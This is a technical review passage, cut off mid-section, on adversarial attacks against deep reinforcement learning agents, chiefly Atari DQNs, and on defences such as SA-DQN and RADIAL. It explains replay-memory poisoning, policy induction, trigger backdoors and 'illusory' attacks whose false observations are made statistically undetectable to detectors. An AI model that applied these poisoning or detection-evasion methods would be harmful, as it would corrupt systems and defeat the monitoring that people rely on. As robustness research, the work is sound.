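Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train in two stages. They first train a "deceptive" agent to earn as little reward as possible in the unattacked game. During the attack, they perturb each input $s$ so that the victim's action probabilities $\pi$ come close to those of the deceptive agent, $\pi^-$:

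$$\min_{\lVert\eta\rVert \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s+\eta)\,\Vert\,\pi^-(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. An example in a grid world shows why planning matters. The agent must move right from a particular square to reach either the goal or a trap. An attacker that always pushes the agent away from its preferred action stops it at that square, which keeps it out of the trap. The deceptive agent instead moves right and heads for the trap.

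However, the deceptive agent learns as if it could take any action, even though the perturbation limit may prevent the attacker from causing some actions. Its plan can therefore depend on a later action that the attacker can't force. PA-AD avoids this problem because its director learns from the effects of the perturbations.

Yu and Sun (2022), in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train an attacker without access to the victim's weights. Their method, AdvRL-GAN, compresses the input into features, adds a learned perturbation to them and decodes the result into an altered image. A second network learns to tell altered images from real ones, which pushes the attacker to produce natural-looking images. The attacker also learns from the victim's lost reward. One part of its training loss depends on which action the victim rates lowest in each state,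 and the attacker can't determine this from the action the victim takes.

### How the transformer uses the past

The Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer, introduced by He and colleagues in 2026, adds a record of the current episode. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence and learns how much weight to give each element. At each step of the attack:

1. The attacker encodes the current state and adds it to the stored states.
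2. A separate network predicts how effective the best available perturbation would be in this state.
3. The transformer receives this prediction along with the stored states, the victim's past actions and the earlier perturbations, and produces a new perturbation in one forward pass.
4. The victim acts on the altered input, and the attacker stores the action and the perturbation.

The transformer weights the past with a mechanism called attention. It computes a query vector $q$ from the current step, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from each step $j$ in its window, including the current one. The output is

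$$o = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Steps whose keys match the query count for more. The default design does this separately for the last 5, 10 and 20 steps, then combines the three outputs using learned weights. At 15 decisions a second, the longest window covers about 1.3 seconds of play. He and colleagues intend the short window to help change the immediate action and the long one to keep successive perturbations working towards the same result.

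The transformer learns from 40,000 recorded episodes of attacks. These come in equal parts from FGSM, the timing rule of Kos and Song, the timing rule of Lin and colleagues, a method called EDGE, and random noise. It learns to produce perturbations that cause a desired action and have a small $L_2$ norm.

### The weighted advantage

Many of the recorded perturbations do little harm, so a network that simply imitated them would learn a mediocre attack. He and colleagues therefore estimate each perturbation's advantage $A$, which measures how much better it serves the attacker than a reference value for the same situation. They calculate it as the difference between two learned estimates, $Q - V$, and then shrink it:

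$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1+\lambda |A|}$$

The formula hardly changes small advantages and keeps large ones below $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09, 1 becomes 0.5 and 100 becomes 0.99. This prevents one badly overestimated value from dominating training. The formula preserves the order of advantages, so it can't by itself change which perturbation the attacker prefers in a given state. Any benefit must come from making the estimates easier to learn from.

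He and colleagues also give a theorem that the weighted advantage guarantees a better lower bound on the attack's performance. But the theorem assumes that the weighted estimate is at least as accurate as the original, which is the main thing in doubt. If the true advantage is 10 and the original estimate is exactly right, weighting with $\lambda = 1$ reduces the estimate to 0.91. The support for the weighting therefore comes from experiments.

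### Results on DQNs

The table compares the transformer with the strongest other attack in each game. The scores are averages over ten runs, and lower scores mean a stronger attack. When the weights were hidden, every attacker used a substitute for the victim agent.

| Game | No attack | Best other attack, weights known | Transformer, weights known | Best other attack, weights hidden | Transformer, weights hidden |
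|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 355.8 | 6.4 (Qiaoben and colleagues) | 6.6 | 40.6 (AdvRL-GAN) | 28.3 |
| Pong | 19.8 | −21.0 (PA-AD) | −21.0 | −13.6 (AdvRL-GAN) | −18.3 |
| Chopper Command | 3,556 | 401 (FGSM) | 409 | 894 (PA-AD) | 569 |
| Seaquest | 2,385 | 17.4 (FGSM) | 18.3 | 168 (Qiaoben and colleagues) | 80.5 |
| Qbert | 17,891 | 48.4 (Qiaoben and colleagues) | 50.6 | unclear | unclear |
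| Space Invaders | 1,005 | 103.4 (Qiaoben and colleagues) | 59.6 | unclear | unclear |

When the attacker had access to the DQN's weights, the transformer had no clear advantage in five of the six games. Even FGSM did slightly more damage in Chopper Command and Seaquest, although FGSM left the DQN with 34.3 points in Breakout. When the weights were hidden, the transformer was clearly the strongest attacker in all four games with usable results.

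The results for hidden weights in Qbert and Space Invaders are probably wrong. Nearly all the averages are identical to those for known weights, even for FGSM, which did far less damage with hidden weights in the other four games. A separate test also gives different scores for the transformer, 599 instead of 50.6 in Qbert and 103.7 instead of 68.6 in Space Invaders.

The pattern doesn't hold for every type of agent. In Breakout with known weights, the transformer left a PPO agent with 6.9 points, compared with 34.3 for the best other attack. Defended DQNs in Pong may be another exception. Under three different defences, the transformer left them with scores of −10.2, −8.2 and −9.7, compared with −4.7, −2.3 and −9.6 for the best other attacks. He and colleagues don't specify whether the attackers had the weights in this test, and they left out Qiaoben and colleagues' method.

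### Does the attacker need memory?

He and colleagues argue that existing attacks are limited, whether or not the attacker has the weights, because each perturbation is too weakly connected to the previous ones. This can't be the underlying reason when the attacker has full information, because the best memoryless attack on the whole frame stack is then as strong as any attack with memory. If a memoryless attack does worse, the cause must be its planning or optimisation. The scores against DQNs are consistent with this, though in Pong they are too close to the minimum to reveal a small difference.

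Connected perturbations don't require memory either. Successive inputs are similar, so a memoryless attacker will often perturb them in similar ways. Korkmaz's highly damaging perturbation in JamesBond never changed.

Memory could help when the weights are hidden, because the victim's past actions contain information about its network. The victim's identity is then a hidden part of the state, like an enemy that has left the screen. Suppose a victim is equally likely to be one of two networks. One perturbation always works on the first network and never on the second, while another does the reverse. A memoryless attacker succeeds half the time on average. An attacker with memory can try one perturbation, see whether the action changes and then use the right one for the rest of the game. Over 20 attempts, it would succeed 97.5% of the time on average.

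The transformer receives the victim's past actions, so it could in principle adapt in this way. But to learn to distinguish between victims, it would need to train on several of them. In the main comparison, He and colleagues used only one substitute per game in the games where they name it, such as an A2C agent for Pong. They also tried training on two or three substitutes in Pong and Qbert, and the final attack was about as strong as with one. If the advantage came from identifying the victim during the game, training on more substitutes should have helped.

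Another explanation is that the transformer learned perturbations that transfer well. Its training episodes came from five kinds of attack, some of which transfer much better than others. In Pong, when the DQN's weights were hidden, FGSM left it with 18.4 points, while EDGE reduced its score to −9.2. A network that learned to favour the more transferable perturbations could outperform FGSM without using past observations.

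### History or weighting?

He and colleagues replaced the weighted advantage with the ordinary one, $A$, and changed nothing else. The table shows how much of the transformer's lead over the next-best attack depended on the weighted advantage when the attacker could not see the DQN's weights.

| Game | Next-best attack | Transformer, ordinary advantage | Transformer, weighted advantage | Share of the lead due to weighting |
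|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 40.6 | 35.3 | 28.3 | 57% |
| Pong | −13.6 | −17.3 | −18.3 | 23% |
| Chopper Command | 894 | 693 | 569 | 38% |
| Seaquest | 168 | 90.2 | 80.5 | 11% |

The transformer would have led in all four games even without the weighting. History may not explain the rest of its lead, because the method also differs from the others in its training data, network and use of advantages. None of the experiments removes the history while keeping everything else the same.

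The most relevant test varied the length of the three windows. The victim was D4PG, a later version of DDPG, rather than a DQN, and it controlled a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper.

| Window lengths, in steps | Victim's average reward |
|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 583.1 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 629.8 |
| 5, 10, 15 | 235.6 |
| 8, 12, 16 | 209.3 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 118.3 |
| 8, 16, 32 | 108.7 |

Extending the longest window from 5 steps to 20 cut the victim's reward by about 80%, which is good evidence that this network produces stronger attacks with a longer history. It doesn't show that the best possible attack on Hopper needs 20 steps, because longer sequences may also make the network easier to train, and some information about the past may compensate for weaknesses in how the network processes the current state.

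Another test replaced the three windows with ordinary self-attention. The three-window version did more damage in 18 of 20 comparisons on control tasks. Both versions use past observations, so the test compares ways of processing them and doesn't show whether using them strengthens the attack.

### Dependence on recorded attacks

The transformer's memory helps little if the model is trained on weak attacks. He et al. trained one version on 20,000 episodes in which FGSM had reduced the reward by more than 80%, and another on 20,000 in which random perturbations had reduced it by no more than half. In Seaquest, the DQN scored 360 points against the first version and 2,326 against the second, almost the same as without an attack. In Qbert, the scores were 237 and 5,021.

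The variety of attacks in the training data may matter too. In Pong, training on 20,000 episodes of one type of attack gave the DQN a score between −15.2 and −9.4, depending on the type. Training on the full set of 40,000 episodes from five attacks gave −21.0 with known weights and −18.3 with hidden ones. The full set has both more episodes and more types of attack, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

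All this preparation happens before the game. During play, the transformer took about 1.6 milliseconds per perturbation in Pong, compared with 5.3 for FGSM, which He and colleagues apparently ran with several gradient steps. However, the window test lists 125 milliseconds for Hopper with the default windows, while the main timing test lists 2.1. An attacker on an Atari agent has about 67 milliseconds per decision, so the difference could determine whether the attack works at normal speed.

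### Were the other attacks at full strength?

Qiaoben and colleagues reported much better results for their own method. In their tests, it reduced a DQN's score to 0 in Space Invaders, −21.0 in Pong and 13.8 in Qbert. When He and colleagues tested the same method, the scores were 103.4, −15.3 and 48.4.

A larger perturbation limit probably doesn't explain all of this. The transformer's limit is an $L_2$ norm of 1.5, which allows an average change of about 0.009 per value if the norm covers the whole stack and pixel values run from 0 to 1. On the same scale, Qiaoben and colleagues used 0.012 in Space Invaders but only 0.004 in Pong and 0.007 in Qbert. The DQNs also differed, and before the attack those in the original tests scored only about half as much in Space Invaders and Qbert. Still, Space Invaders was the one game where the transformer clearly did better with known weights, and that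 advantage might disappear against a stronger version of the older method.

PA-AD may also have been weaker than it should have been in the tests by He and colleagues. It did more damage than FGSM to a DQN with known weights in only two of six games, whereas Sun, Zheng and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier attacks in every environment they tested, including Atari games. PA-AD can choose any action that FGSM can cause, so a well-trained version should usually do at least as well.

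AdvRL-GAN performed about as well in tests by He and colleagues as in Yu and Sun's original tests, at least against A3C agents. With the victim's weights hidden from the attacker, Yu and Sun reduced the score to 38.2 in Breakout, −12.1 in Pong and 1,767 in Chopper Command. He and colleagues report 45.3, −11.4 and 1,906. But Yu and Sun trained the attacker on the victim's own responses, while He and colleagues trained it on a substitute. The comparison is fair if nobody can query the victim, but using a substitute removes the main advantage of AdvRL-GAN, which Yu and Sun designed to avoid relying on transfer.

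He and colleagues also don't give perturbation limits for the other attacks, so readers can't tell how much of the transformer's advantage comes from choosing better perturbations and how much from the size of those perturbations.

### Limits that tie each perturbation to the last

Some attackers need a memory because of the rules they must follow. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, point out that real disturbances rarely change completely from one moment to the next. A wind that blows hard from one side will probably still do so a moment later. They therefore add a second limit, $\bar\epsilon$, on how much the perturbation can change in one step:

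$$\lVert \eta_t \rVert \le \epsilon, \qquad \lVert \eta_t - \eta_{t-1} \rVert \le \bar\epsilon$$

Two perturbations within the first limit can differ by at most $2\epsilon$, so the second limit has no effect if $\bar\epsilon$ is $2\epsilon$ or more. Liang and colleagues generally set $\bar\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/5$. An attacker that has raised an input by $\epsilon$ then needs ten steps to bring it to $\epsilon$ below its true value.

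This attacker must remember its last perturbation, but nothing older. If $\eta^-$ is that perturbation, the lowest return it can force is

$$W(s,\eta^-) = \min_{\substack{\lVert\eta\rVert\le\epsilon \\ \lVert\eta-\eta^-\rVert\le\bar\epsilon}} \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma W(s',\eta)\,\big]$$

The extra limit can never make the best possible attack stronger, because it only removes options. But Liang and colleagues argue that it can help an attacker that has to learn, by giving it fewer perturbations to search through. In one common version of Hopper, which has 11 inputs, reducing the range of perturbations allowed on each input to a fifth shrinks the search space by a factor of about 49 million. This helps only if the smaller space still contains strong attacks. That is plausible in balancing tasks, where a steady push to one side can be harder to resist than alternating pushes.

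The experiments used PPO agents in simulated walking tasks. One agent trained to resist ordinary attacks kept its balance against them but tended to fall to one side under coupled attacks. Testing a defence only against unconnected perturbations can therefore miss a weakness to steady ones.

For a DQN, the effect would depend on what the network responds to. The unit described earlier compares successive frames using weights $w$. Without the second limit, an attacker that alters each frame on arrival can shift this unit's output by up to $2\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ in one step. An $L_\infty$ limit of $\bar\epsilon = \epsilon/5$ on the change reduces this to $0.2\,\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, a tenth as much. The attacker can still shift the output of a unit that responds to an object's position by the full amount, by building up a perturbation gradually and then holding it. This difference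 is a prediction, because Liang and colleagues did not attack a DQN.

### Keeping false observations consistent

An attacker may also use past frames to avoid detection. If it moves the ball in Pong for one frame and then shows the ball in its true place again, the ball appears to jump. Each frame may look normal, but a detector that predicts the next frame from the previous ones could flag the jump. To avoid this, the attacker has to keep the false ball on a plausible path, so it must remember where it last showed the ball and which way the ball was moving.

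*Illusory Attacks* (2022) bases this idea on information theory. In the ideal case, the victim's observations and actions under attack have exactly the same probabilities as in an unattacked game:

$$P_{\text{att}}(o_0,a_0,o_1,\dots,o_t) = P(o_0,a_0,o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

A detector that uses only these observations and actions then raises the alarm equally often whether or not there is an attack. This is true however far the false observations are from the real ones, so the attack can remain undetectable even with a large perturbation limit. A detector that also receives the rewards might still detect a mismatch between them and the apparent state of the game.

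To meet this condition, the attacker in effect runs a second, imaginary game alongside the real one. After each action, it shows the victim an observation that could have followed from the previous false one. The attacker's choice therefore depends on both the real state and the imaginary one. The condition makes the attack harder to detect, but at the same perturbation limit the attack can't do more damage than the best attack without it.

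*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2025, applies a similar idea to images. It uses a diffusion model, which generates a picture by gradually removing noise, to create false observations that look realistic and fit the preceding frames. These can change what the scene appears to show, such as where an object is, which small pixel changes rarely do. The attack defeated defences that had withstood large perturbations of the usual kind. It succeeds largely because it can change the content of the image, and it uses the history mainly to keep the false images believable.

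## Perturbed observations in the replay memory

An attack during training can do lasting damage to a DQN because the replay memory stores each perturbed observation and the agent learns from it repeatedly. Unperturbed observations in the memory can limit this damage. An attack after training leaves the network's weights unchanged.

### How often the agent replays a transition

With the usual Atari settings, the agent trains on one batch of 32 transitions after every four new ones, as Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) describe in *Prioritized Experience Replay*. A transition therefore stays in a memory of one million for 250,000 updates, and each of the 32 draws in an update has a one-in-a-million chance of selecting it. The average number of draws is

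$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{4}\times\frac{32}{1{,}000{,}000}=\frac{32}{4}=8$$

The chance that the agent never draws a particular transition is about $e^{-8}$, or 1 in 3,000, regardless of the size of the memory. Nearly everything the attacker gets into the memory therefore affects training.

Each transition contains two overlapping frame stacks, one for the current state and one for the next, which together span five frames. If the attacker alters a frame as it arrives, the altered version therefore appears in five transitions, and the agent trains on it about 40 times.

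The size of the memory determines how long a perturbed transition can do harm. With the usual training schedule, a memory ten times as large as the standard one would keep perturbed transitions for ten million steps instead of one million, though the agent would still draw each one about eight times. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) found in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* that a standard DQN gained almost nothing from this larger memory.

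Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, point out that methods without a replay memory, such as PPO, normally discard older samples as the policy changes, so an attacker must keep producing new perturbations for the current policy.

Some DQNs use prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large Bellman errors more often. In one version that Schaul and colleagues tested, the probability of drawing a transition is roughly proportional to its error raised to the power 0.6. A perturbed transition with ten times the usual error would then come up about four times as often. The algorithm partly compensates by giving such transitions less weight in each update, and it compensates fully by the end of training. Prioritised replay could therefore strengthen an attack early in training, though this is only inferred from the formula.

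### How a wrong value spreads to earlier states

A perturbed input can cause errors in other states through the Bellman target. Suppose the agent moves from state A to B and then to C, with no reward for either move. The best action in C is really worth 0.5, but a perturbation makes the network estimate 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for moving from B to C is 0.891 instead of 0.495. Once the network has learned this value, the target for moving from A to B becomes 0.882 instead of 0.490. If nothing corrects the error, it shrinks by only 1% per step.

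The error takes time to spread because the target network computes the targets. The value of B does not affect the target for A until the algorithm next refreshes that network, so the error moves back about one transition per refresh.

Errors that raise a Q-value spread more easily than errors that lower it, because the target uses only the highest value in the next state. In the earlier Pong example, "up" was worth 1.0 and "down" 0.8. Overrating "down" by 0.5 raises the highest value to 1.3, while underrating it by 0.5 leaves the target unchanged. Underrating "up" by 0.5 lowers the highest value only to 0.8, since "down" takes its place. But an overrated action is easier to correct, because the agent tries it and learns its true value.

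Small errors at many states can add up. For a fixed policy without randomness, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, prove that the error in a state's value equals the sum of the Bellman errors from that state onwards. With discounting, the same argument gives

$$Q(s_t,a_t) - Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{H-1} \gamma^{\,k-t} e_k, \qquad e_k = Q(s_k,a_k) - r_k - \gamma\, Q(s_{k+1},a_{k+1})$$

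where $H$ is the step at which the episode ends. If every $e_k$ is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the value is wrong by about 1 over a long game, although the squared error at each step is only 0.0001. If the signs were random, the total would typically be about 0.07. Xu and colleagues studied ordinary training errors, not attacks, but the formula holds whatever the cause. An attacker who can push the errors in the same direction could therefore do much more harm than noise of the same size. To change the agent's behaviour, though, the errors must affect some actions more than others, since raising all the Q-values in a state equally leaves their order unchanged.

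Errors can also spread to similar states, because one network estimates all the values. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes how this can create a feedback loop. Training that raises the value of an action in one state also raises its value in a similar next state, which raises the target again. When the agent keeps replaying a single transition, the reward and discount factor limit this growth. In the extreme case where the network gives both states the same values, the value approaches $r/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99.

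### The policy induction attack

Behzadan and Munir designed their policy induction attack to exploit this learning process. The attacker knows the input format and the reward function, but not the victim's weights or exact architecture. It can estimate how often the victim refreshes its target network, and it observes the victim's interactions with the game as they happen.

Before the victim starts learning, the attacker trains a DQN on a reward it chooses. The resulting adversarial policy is the behaviour it wants the victim to learn. The attacker also creates a surrogate, a replica of the victim with random starting weights, which learns alongside the victim instead of from old recordings.

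At each step of the victim's training, the attacker intercepts the next state and finds the action the adversarial policy would take there. It perturbs the state so that the replica gives this action the highest Q-value, then passes the altered state to the victim. The replica also trains on the altered transition so that it stays similar to the victim. If the perturbation transfers to the victim, the victim takes the attacker's action, and its Bellman target for the previous step uses that action's inflated value.

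The attacker can't change the score, so training can counteract the attack. If the forced action loses a point, the victim stores the loss along with the altered image, and training lowers the value of that action for that image. The attacker then needs a new perturbation to make the victim choose the same bad action again.

Behzadan and Munir tested the components of the attack separately on a DQN learning Pong. The game had three actions, and the input was a stack of four 80 by 80 images. At regular intervals during training, they drew 100 pairs of consecutive states from the replay memory and tried to make the network choose a random wrong action in the second state of each pair. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack succeeded every time. FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations of training. More than 70% of the perturbations from both methods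 also affected a second network, but its similar architecture and training on the same replay memory probably made transfer easier.

The full attack used an adversarial policy trained to lose, with the negative of the game score as its reward. The attacked agent's reward quickly fell below that of an agent training normally, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

This shows that an attacker without access to the weights can ruin a DQN's training run, but it is weaker evidence that the victim learned the attacker's policy. The attack continued throughout, so the agent may have lost because the perturbations forced wrong moves at each step, because it had learned the wrong values, or both. A losing policy is also easy to induce, since many different mistakes lead to a loss. Even without an attack, the victim needed about 1.5 million iterations to win 51% of the time against a modest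 computer opponent.

### Attacking only some observations

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, ran a test that separates these effects better. This time the attacker had the victim's weights and perturbed each observation with a fixed probability $p$, using untargeted FGSM with a limit of 0.004, or about one grey level. The victims were DQNs playing Breakout and Pong, and the attack began when their scores were near their peak.

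When $p$ was 0.2 or 0.4, the agent's score fell steadily to a low point and then recovered while the attack continued. When $p$ was 0.8 or 1.0, the score did not recover before the experiment ended. On unaltered frames, the agents that recovered then played almost as well as an agent that had never been attacked, but those that did not recover played much worse. The attack had therefore damaged what those agents had learned, as well as forcing wrong moves during training.

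Training under attack also made the agents more resistant later. When Behzadan and Munir perturbed every observation after training, the agents that had trained under attack scored higher than those that hadn't. But the test used the same method and limit as training, so it doesn't show whether the agents would resist a different attack.

Behzadan and Munir attribute the turning point to the contents of the replay memory. At first, random batches contain too few perturbed transitions for the agent to learn how to respond to them. Once the batches contain enough, the agent adapts. This explains why the score falls before it recovers, but not why more frequent attacks prevent recovery.

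### How the replay memory dilutes an attack

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, argue that the agent can recover only if unperturbed transitions outnumber perturbed ones, which requires $p$ to be below 0.5. They tested a DQN on CartPole with the same four values of $p$, and it again recovered at 0.2 and 0.4 but not at 0.8 or 1.0 during the experiment.

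These results fit a threshold of 0.5 but don't establish it, because neither set of experiments included any value between 0.4 and 0.8. The derivation is also doubtful, because it requires the share of unperturbed transitions to keep rising. Under a constant attack, that share settles at a fixed level once the memory has been overwritten.

The share of perturbed transitions also depends on how one counts them. If the memory stores each altered input as the end of one transition and the start of the next, the share with at least one altered input is $1-(1-p)^2$.

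| Probability of perturbing each input | Transitions with at least one altered input | Outcome in Breakout, Pong and CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | recovered |
| 0.4 | 64% | recovered |
| 0.8 | 96% | did not recover during the test |
| 1.0 | 100% | did not recover during the test |

By this count, the agents recovered even when most of their transitions contained an altered input.

A simple calculation shows why no single threshold should apply to every game. Suppose the network can't tell altered inputs from normal ones in a particular situation. A share $f$ of the stored examples gives one action a target that is too high by $b$, and the rest give it the correct target $y$. The value that minimises the average squared error is

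$$Q = (1-f)\,y + f\,(y+b) = y + f b$$

If a fraction $f$ of the examples are perturbed and their targets are off by $b$, the unperturbed examples reduce the average error to $fb$. In the Pong illustration, the network starts to prefer "down" when $fb$ exceeds the action gap of 0.2. This happens when more than 20% of the examples are perturbed if their targets overrate "down" by 1, or more than 80% if they overrate it by 0.25.

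If the network can distinguish altered inputs from unaltered ones, it can learn separate values for them, and the unaltered examples no longer dilute the error. This can help the agent, because the stored rewards are real and it can learn from them how to act on an altered image. That would explain how the agents adapted at low values of $p$ without losing their normal play.

The memory also delays the attack's effect. If the attack begins when a memory of $N$ transitions is full, the share that starts from an altered input after $m$ steps is

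$$f(m) = p\,\frac{m}{N}, \qquad m \le N$$

The replay memory in Behzadan and Hsu's experiments held 50,000 transitions. At a $p$ of 0.8, about 40% of these would start from a perturbed observation after 25,000 steps of the attack, and 80% after 50,000. Behzadan and Hsu attribute the early peaks in the score at higher attack probabilities to unperturbed experience left in the memory. These peaks disappeared about 50,000 steps after the attack began, when new transitions had replaced all the old ones. Their analysis assumes that every transition is equally likely to be drawn, but their CartPole agent used prioritised replay.

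After an attack ends, new unperturbed transitions gradually replace the perturbed ones in the replay memory. An Atari agent with a memory of one million transitions would still have some perturbed ones nearly a million steps later, or about 18 hours at 15 decisions a second.

### Random noise in the weights

An agent can also explore by adding noise to its weights instead of sometimes taking a random action. In one such design, NoisyNet, each noisy weight has the form $\mu + \sigma\xi$, where the network learns $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and the algorithm repeatedly redraws the random number $\xi$. An attacker's replica has different noise, which might make perturbations computed on it less likely to transfer to the agent.

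In *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) compared NoisyNet with an ordinary DQN in three Atari games, including Enduro and Assault. They attacked both with the policy induction method, without access to the victim's weights, using FGSM with perturbations limited to 1/255. The ordinary DQN got steadily worse in all three games. NoisyNet's performance fell less, and in Assault the attack hardly affected it.

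Results conflict on whether weight noise protects agents that have finished training. In the 2018 experiments, NoisyNet withstood attacks better than the ordinary DQN, even when the attacker had the weights. In the 2017 experiments on Breakout and Pong, agents that explored with random actions did better under attack than NoisyNet agents. The two studies used different games, and many of the agents in the 2017 study had trained under attack. The 2017 study also found that NoisyNet's score fell further during training but began to recover sooner. The evidence that weight noise helps is therefore strongest for attackers who don't have the weights, and that evidence comes from only three games.

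### Hidden behaviour from a few altered transitions

In much recent work on poisoning, the attacker tries to plant a backdoor instead of ruining the agent's play. The agent behaves normally until a trigger pattern appears in its input, and then takes an action that the attacker chose. *UNIDOOR* (2025) distinguishes attackers who intercept data between the agent and the game from those who edit the replay memory directly. An attacker with access to the memory can choose which past transitions to change, and can alter their states, actions and rewards. In *TooBadRL* (2025), the attacker also replaces some of the agent's actions during training, and the altered transitions go into the replay memory for later updates.

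These attacks need far fewer perturbed transitions than the attacks of Behzadan and Munir. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) reports preliminary results for DQNs learning Qbert and Breakout from a malicious simulator that does not change the rewards. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time at poisoning rates of 0.3% and 1%, with little or no loss of normal score. At the 0.3% rate, a memory of one million transitions would hold 3,000 poisoned ones, and about one batch in ten would contain a poisoned transition at the usual settings.

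Unperturbed experience gives little protection here because it doesn't contain the trigger. An agent that has learned to treat the trigger as a separate situation learns its values for that situation almost entirely from poisoned examples, so $f$ is close to 1 there even if it is 0.003 across the whole memory. FGSM perturbations are harder for the agent to link to one fixed response because they change with each input and with the victim's weights. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) cites earlier findings that only some training states strongly influence learning, so an attacker who can poison only a limited number of transitions can concentrate on those states.

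Foley and colleagues planted hidden behaviour in PPO agents by making small changes to the training observations, without altering rewards or actions. The attacker had access to the agents' weights. In Seaquest, they altered 25% of the observations by at most one grey level per colour value. This raised the probability of moving left in one chosen state from about 0.1% to 77%, but also cut the average score from 1,696 to 1,126. When they computed the perturbations on a different network, the attack failed in Breakout, even with every observation altered by up to eight grey levels. Perturbations that mislead a second network when it acts, as most of Behzadan and Munir's did in Pong, won't necessarily train it to behave as the attacker intended.

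An attacker who can change the rewards has a more direct method, because the false reward goes straight into the Bellman target. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), which concerns a wireless network controlled by reinforcement learning, considers an attacker that reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the agent is doing well. The agent then learns that good actions are harmful. An attacker who can change only the observations can't do this, since the true reward stays in the memory and keeps correcting the agent's value estimates.

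## Defences, and agents that use their own past observations

Behzadan and Munir found that DQNs trained on perturbed frames resisted the same attack better. Zhang and colleagues tried this defence against a stronger attack, and it failed. They perturbed half the frames during training, then attacked the finished agents with ten-step PGD, limiting perturbations to 1/255. The agents scored −21 in Pong, 0 in Freeway, 9 in BankHeist and 14 in RoadRunner, much like DQNs with no defence. Without an attack, they played worse than undefended DQNs, averaging 10 points in Pong instead of 21.

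Defences that build the perturbation into the loss function work much better at this limit. An agent can also use its past observations as a defence, because a false observation may not fit with them. There is less evidence for this approach, and little of it comes from tests against attackers who know how the defence works.

### SA-DQN: keeping the best action ahead

The defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, SA-DQN, adds a penalty to the usual Bellman loss. If $a^*$ is the best action on the unaltered input $s$, and $B(s)$ contains every input within the perturbation limit, the penalty is

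$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{s}\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\;-c\Big\}$$

The inner part finds the perturbation that most raises another action's value relative to that of $a^*$. In the earlier Pong illustration, "up" led by 0.2 and the attack moved the gap by 0.28, so "down" finished ahead by 0.08, which would be the penalty. Training lowers the penalty until $a^*$ leads by at least a small constant $c$ under every perturbation. The penalty treats the network's own choice as the correct label, so it makes the agent's choices consistent but doesn't improve them.

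Training therefore has to find the worst perturbation for every input in a batch. PGD may miss it and so underestimate the penalty. The alternative is to calculate bounds that contain every output the network could produce. Interval bound propagation is a cheap way to do this. Suppose each input $j$ to a layer lies within $r_j$ of a central value $\mu_j$. With weights $W_{ij}$ and constants $b_i$, each output lies within $r'_i$ of $\mu'_i$, where

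$$\mu'_i=\sum_j W_{ij}\,\mu_j+b_i,\qquad r'_i=\sum_j |W_{ij}|\,r_j$$

The program repeats this for every layer, applying the activation function to both ends of each interval, until it has a lower bound $\underline{Q}$ and an upper bound $\overline{Q}$ on each action's Q-value.

These bounds are safe but often too wide, because they treat the units in a layer as if they could vary independently. Suppose two units copy the same pixel and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but the intervals allow anything from $-2\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$. SA-DQN can use either PGD or a somewhat tighter form of these bounds.

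### RADIAL: penalising costly overlaps

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, object that not every change of action matters. Their method, RADIAL, combines the ordinary loss with an adversarial one:

$$L=\kappa L_{\text{nom}}+(1-\kappa)L_{\text{adv}},\qquad L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\,\max\big(0,\;\overline{Q}(s,y)-\underline{Q}(s,a)+\eta\big)\Big]$$

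Here $a$ is the action taken, $y$ runs over the actions, and $Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)$ is how much lower the Q-value of $y$ is than that of $a$, or zero if it isn't lower. The second factor measures how far the upper bound for $y$ exceeds the lower bound for $a$. The margin $\eta$ is half of $Q_{\text{diff}}$, so training also encourages some distance between the two intervals.

Suppose "up" has a Q-value of 1.0 and a lower bound of 0.85. "Down" has a Q-value of 0.8 and an upper bound of 0.95, and standing still has a Q-value of 0.1 and an upper bound of 0.90. The penalty is 0.04 for "down" and 0.45 for standing still. "Down" could overtake "up" by more than standing still could, but choosing it by mistake would lower the Q-value by only 0.2, compared with 0.9 for standing still. SA-DQN would instead concentrate on the action that could overtake "up" by the most, even if choosing that action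 would lower the Q-value only slightly.

### CAR-DQN: training on the worst Bellman error

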